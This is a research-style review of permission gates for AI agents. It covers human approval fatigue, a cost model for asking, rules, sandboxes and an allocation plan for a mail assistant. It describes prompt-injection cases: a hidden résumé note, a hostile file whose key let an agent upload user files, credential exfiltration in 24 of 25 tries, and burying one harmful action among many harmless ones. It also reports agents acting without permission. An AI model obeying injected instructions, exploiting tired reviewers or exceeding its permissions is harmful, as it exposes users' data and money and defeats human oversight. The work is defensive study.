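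This research describes how people can stop reading a prompt they have seen too often, or read it without understanding it. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings found that a warning's effect depends heavily on its design, so people ignore some warnings more than others.

Fatigue within a session could explain why testers in Anthropic's study went from catching 17% of dangerous commands to catching 5%. But they approved about 83% of them early on, before they had seen many prompts. Some may have already been in the habit of approving prompts in their own work. Others may not have recognized the danger, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

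Developers' own accounts give more direct evidence of fatigue. In the survey, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another described reading nothing when work was due in three hours. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default.

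Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably an underestimate, because it is self-reported. Their volunteers, recruited through professional contacts and social media, may also have had stronger views about permissions than most developers. The clearest reason for caution is that 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, but if Anthropic's testers did the same, it didn't help most of them.

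Careful reading also takes time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds when people saw a short description and 38.6 seconds when they also saw the original instructions and a log of earlier steps. At that rate, a developer with 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on the short version or 64 minutes on the full one. If nearly all the prompts are harmless, approving them without reading carefully may be a sensible use of time on most days, but it fails when a request is dangerous.

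People can also miss an attack without seeing many prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people three tasks each with an agent that had been tampered with. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. When the only warning was a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed anything odd. With an alert that interrupted them at the suspicious output, 25.0% did. People with technical expertise did no better than the rest. Three tasks are too few to cause much fatigue, and participants described concentrating so hard on the task that they overlooked the warnings. The study didn't involve approving tool calls, so its rates aren't comparable to the 13.6%.

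Yan's experiment is rough evidence that fatigue isn't the whole explanation, because the groups that saw fewer prompts approved more of the overreach they were asked about. The group that saw every action got 18 prompts and approved 40.3% of the overreach. A second group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for most of them. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts and approved 66.8%. A third group, in which a model handled some of the actions, saw 10 prompts and approved 46.1%.

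This result is weak evidence against fatigue, because the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes and even 18 prompts may not tire anyone. The group with rules also saw a different selection of actions, and Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment. But the result does not support the hope that people will read the remaining prompts more carefully once the unnecessary ones are gone.

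## Choosing which calls to block, allow or send to a person

A gate can use fixed rules, an automatic reviewer and a person, so the developer has to choose which of them decides each call. Rules and automatic reviewers can work at any hour. A rule also gives the same result every time, but it can check only the conditions someone wrote down, and a reviewer can judge only from the information it receives. The mail assistant's owner may have information that both lack, such as that Harlow phoned yesterday about its new bank. But the owner tires of prompts, can miss a dangerous one, and is often away.

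*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that people are indispensable because some decisions depend on facts that are missing from the user's request and that no model, however capable, can supply. This seems right, but a person can sometimes supply those facts before the agent makes a tool call. If the owner enters Harlow's new account in the supplier file after the phone call, a fixed rule can check every later payment against it.

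### What products offer users

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems, dated 2024 to 2026, that let individual users set permissions for an agent. They identified three common aims, and no system fully achieves all three. Twelve systems try to reduce the work of setting permissions, eleven define their rules formally, and twelve enforce their rules without relying on a model's judgement.

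The five commercial agents they tried mostly offered either constant prompts or a reviewer that users could barely see or control:

- ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and users couldn't approve anything in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.
- The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it still created an email draft without asking. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.
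- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder within a session.
- Codex let users turn its reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once.

With a switch like the one in Codex, the owner of the mail assistant couldn't have a model review replies and still approve payments personally. Michael and Roesner tested the products without access to their code, and the products may have changed since. The products did better than the research proposals in one respect, since most let users change their permissions later and only six of the 21 proposals clearly do.

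Wang and colleagues counted features in 21 production systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval during a run, and 14 accept written policies. They found no system that uses a model to check actions against the user's request. This finding is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic had released in March, so the result is weak evidence that companies have rejected automated review.

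### A test for when to ask

Let p be the chance that a call is harmful, L the loss if it runs, c the chance that the person catches it, and k the cost of interrupting them. Asking is better than allowing the call when

p × L × c > k.

The gate can also refuse the call. Let b be the cost of refusing a harmless one, such as the time the owner needs to do the job by hand. If the person never refuses a harmless call, the expected costs are:

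- allow: pL
- ask: k + p(1 − c)L
- deny: (1 − p)b

The example below covers an edit to a project file that the user can restore and two payments to new accounts. Its inputs are illustrative, not measured.

| Call | p | L | k | b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| File edit | 0.1% | £20 | £0.30 | £2 |
| Payment of £450 | 0.5% | £450 | £1 | £20 |
| Payment of £4,000 | 1% | £4,000 | £1 | £20 |

The next table gives the expected loss from each decision, with the lowest for each catch rate in bold. The catch rates of 60% and 14% are close to the best and worst results in the approval experiments described earlier.

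| Call | Catch rate | Allow | Ask | Deny |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| File edit | 60% | **£0.02** | £0.31 | £2.00 |
| File edit | 14% | **£0.02** | £0.32 | £2.00 |
| Payment of £450 | 60% | £2.25 | **£1.90** | £19.90 |
| Payment of £450 | 14% | **£2.25** | £2.94 | £19.90 |
| Payment of £4,000 | 60% | £40.00 | **£17.00** | £19.80 |
| Payment of £4,000 | 14% | £40.00 | £35.40 | **£19.80** |

Asking a person about the file edit costs more than it saves, even if they catch every harmful edit, because that would save only 2p per edit. For the payments, asking is best if the person catches 60% of harmful calls. If they catch only 14%, it is cheaper to allow the smaller payment and refuse the larger one. A low catch rate therefore weakens the case for asking, but the better alternative may be to refuse a call that could do serious damage.

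The test treats each prompt separately, but every prompt may make the person less careful with the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer caught everything up to a certain number of prompts, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, sending every action for review let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only 64% of actions let through 42%.

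Turan simulated reviewers rather than studying people, and acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that they tire. But it shows that k should include each prompt's effect on later ones. It also suggests an attack in which someone buries one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, this succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the gate sent 88% of them to a reviewer. When the gate sent 26%, the attack didn't start to work until after about 100 harmless actions.

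The value of p is also partly a matter of opinion. Turan had a model label the same 125 actions in the roles of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45.

### Rules that users write themselves

Users could in principle avoid many prompts by setting rules in advance. Yan's August 2026 experiment compared this with approving each action and with automated review. The tasks required 11 of the 18 actions in its simulated day, and the other 7 were overreach. The people who wrote rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

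| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The time for user-written rules includes the time spent setting them. Each group lost little required work. People who approved each action let 94.1% of the required actions run, and 96.9% ran with automated review. Among the first 94 participants, recruited before Yan added people to the rules group only, those with rules completed slightly more required work than either other group.

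The rules blocked less overreach mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

This is partly because the categories were broad. Someone who forbade all spending would also have blocked the airport ride that the task required. But every action that read private information was overreach, so "never" wouldn't have blocked anything the task required there, and 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask". Their choice was understandable, because they couldn't know in advance which cases would come up.

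The difference from approving each action is fairly solid, at about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference from automated review was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The reviewing model could only allow an action or send it to the participant, so the experiment didn't test a reviewer that can block. The model sent the participant all 7 overreach actions and 3 required ones. Blocking those 10 instead would have stopped all the overreach, but also the 3 required actions.

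This suggests that the mail assistant's framework should offer narrower rules than "spending money". Yan proposes that the system learn from repeated decisions, for example by suggesting an "allow" rule for one recipient after the user has approved several messages to them.

### Prompts that state the consequence

When a framework has to ask the user, it can try to raise c by improving the prompt. The November 2026 study by Hossain and colleagues, cited earlier, tested a prompt that shows how a call fits into the workflow. The prompt quotes the user's original restriction, gives the exact call, and describes the combined effect in a sentence or two, with links to the events behind it. In the auditor example, it shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the call would send it to the auditor. The user then judges whether that breaks the restriction.

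The fairest comparison is with a log that listed the same facts in chronological order. After adjustment, the share of unsafe requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new prompt than with the log. But the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the study can't establish that stating the consequence helps. Giving people the relevant facts at all made a bigger difference. People took a median of 33.2 seconds per decision with the new prompt, about 5 seconds less than with the log.

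It didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. With either prompt, people approved 7 of 30 such requests. A wrong statement could also mislead someone who would have found the truth in the log, and the study didn't test this.

The software that supplies these statements tracks which files came from which others. Of 120 violations, it detected 107, missed 7, and lacked the information to decide on 6. When Hossain and colleagues used it to block calls directly, unsafe actions by one agent fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100. But when records were incomplete, blocking every undecided call reduced the share of harmless runs completed to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending undecided calls to a person, with a note of what is missing. This seems a better use of the owner's attention than asking about calls the software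 can already judge.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

Before the run starts, the owner could also approve a plan such as "read this week's invoices, match them to the ledger, and pay the ones that are due". This takes one decision, made before the agent has read any hostile text.

However, a plan can't include what the agent will learn later. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) had a model write plans for the AgentDojo tasks from only the user's request and the list of tools. No person approved these plans, but they show how much a plan can specify in advance. About 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out, and 61% of the steps put no limit on a tool's arguments. The owner's plan also permits payments without naming the accounts, so the gate still has to check where each account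 number came from.

An agent can also check in with the user during a task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places these checks to minimize the expected total time, including the time to find a mistake and redo the work after it. In a study with 48 people, this reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The method assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, so it would help with a badly organized spreadsheet, but the user has to check a payment before the agent makes it.

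### Sandboxes and reversible actions

A sandbox removes the need to ask a person about anything that stays inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported an 84% fall in Claude Code's permission prompts in internal use, but didn't give the number of sessions or users. Anthropic's later *How we contain Claude across products* repeats the figure without mentioning that it came from internal use. The figure also doesn't measure harm. A similar fall in prompts is plausible elsewhere, but it depends on how much of the work stays inside the sandbox.

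Claude Code's sandbox limits which files a command can change and which servers it can contact. Both limits matter because an agent with open network access could leak any secrets it can read, and one with open file access could change files that let it escape the sandbox.

The agent can still damage files inside the sandbox or misuse a server it is allowed to contact. Claude Cowork's sandbox, for example, allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because the agent needed them. A hostile file in a user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's access key, and the agent used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own key. The mail assistant's connection to the bank has the same weakness.

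A sandbox can still help where approval fails completely. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had entered the instruction, a check on what the user wanted would have found nothing unusual. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of Claude's reach and blocked the connection would have prevented the leak.

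Making an action reversible reduces L instead of p. The assistant can save a reply as a draft instead of sending it, or move a message to the trash instead of deleting it. Cowork can mount a folder so that the agent can edit files but not delete them. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by an undo button.

These measures work only if someone notices the mistake in time. A one-hour delay on payments doesn't help if the owner first sees the stranger's invoice at the end of the month. Some effects can't be reversed, such as a supplier reading the company's bank balance.

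### Sending only flagged calls to closer review

Fast checks can decide most calls and leave only the doubtful ones for a slower reviewer. The version of Shavit's system that blocked the fewest harmless tasks allows calls that only read the user's own data. Ordinary code compares the rest with the plan's tools and argument limits, and a reasoning model reviews any call that doesn't fit. The model receives the request, the plan and earlier calls, but no tool results.

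Shavit replayed recorded runs of GPT-4o on 76 AgentDojo tasks. The reasoning model let through 7 of 28 harmless calls that the code had flagged and none of 226 harmful ones. This reduced the share of harmless tasks with a flagged call from 27.6% to 21.1%. A person answering the remaining flags would still be interrupted in about one harmless task in five.

Closer review can't correct a harmful call that nobody flagged. If the plan includes `send_money` but doesn't specify the account, a payment to the stranger fits the plan. Without any checks, 45.7% of attacks succeeded in the recorded runs, and the code alone would have reduced this to 4.3%. That estimate comes from replaying the runs, which assumes that the agent doesn't look for another route after a refusal. The results also come from an old model. In a small pilot with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without the checks, so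 the pilot couldn't show whether the checks help. A simpler defence, in which a model chooses the relevant tools before the run, reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 6.5% without reducing the number of completed tasks.

### When nobody is there to answer

If the assistant processes the inbox at night, the framework has to replace "ask" with something else:

- **Deny.** The assistant skips the payment, continues with the other messages and lists the refusal in its morning report. This suits calls that the rest of the job doesn't depend on.
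- **Wait.** The framework holds the call until the owner is back. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then resumes. This suits calls that are probably right and can be late.
- **Stop.** The framework ends the run. This suits signs that someone has misled the agent, such as payment requests for a third unknown account after two refusals.

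CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM, can block a request or pause for a person's approval. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which one rule ended the run when a user asked to delete every customer contact. A reworded request got past that rule, and the agent wrote code to delete a database. A separate approval rule then paused the run until a person confirmed. But operators can also configure CUGA to approve such calls automatically, and with that setting the deletion would have gone ahead without a person's approval.

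Questions accumulate while they wait for an answer, and an owner who finds 40 of them in the morning may approve the whole list. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that the load grows with the number of agents, and that reviewers can fall behind long before anything visibly fails. The framework should limit how many calls can wait and refuse those that expire. It also has to check the approval record again before running a held call, because the supplier file may have changed overnight.

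### An allocation for the mail assistant

The following allocation assumes a framework that can label data and keep its policy out of the agent's reach. The payment limits are examples.

| Call | Owner present | Owner away | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail, the ledger or the supplier file | Allow | Allow | Reading does little harm until the assistant sends or changes something, and the gate checks those calls |
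| Save a draft or file a message | Allow | Allow | The owner can undo it |
| Send information to someone who may not read it | Deny | Deny | The labels settle the question, and nobody can undo the disclosure |
| Send any other reply to a known supplier | Allow | Allow | The recipient may read everything in it, and such replies are too frequent to ask about |
| Send any other reply to a stranger | Automatic reviewer, which can ask the owner | Save as a draft | Fixed rules can't judge whether the wording commits the owner to something |
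| Pay an account on file, up to £500 each and £2,000 a day | Allow | Allow | A rule can check the account and the total, and the limits cap the loss |
| Pay an account on file above those limits | Ask | Wait | Such payments are rare and costly, and the owner may know whether the bill is right |
| Pay a new account | Deny until the owner adds it to the supplier file | Deny | A phone call to the supplier is a better check than a click |
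| Change the payment rules or the supplier file | Deny | Deny | An email could otherwise lead the assistant to authorize its own payments |

Refusing small payments to new accounts is the most debatable choice. The illustrative calculation assumed that one such request in 200 is fraudulent, and at that rate refusing a £450 payment cost far more than allowing it or asking. But strangers who learn that small invoices get through will send more of them. If one request in 20 were fraudulent, refusing would cost £19.00, compared with £20.35 for a prompt that catches 14% of frauds. The phone call is also needed only once for each supplier, while a prompt would appear with every invoice until the account is on file.

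Under this allocation, the assistant would still pay a mistaken £300 bill from Harlow. A daily list of payments would let the owner notice the mistake and ask for the money back. In the earlier example of 20 invoices a week, 17 go to accounts on file. If two of those exceed the limits, the owner answers two questions about payments and makes at most three phone calls.
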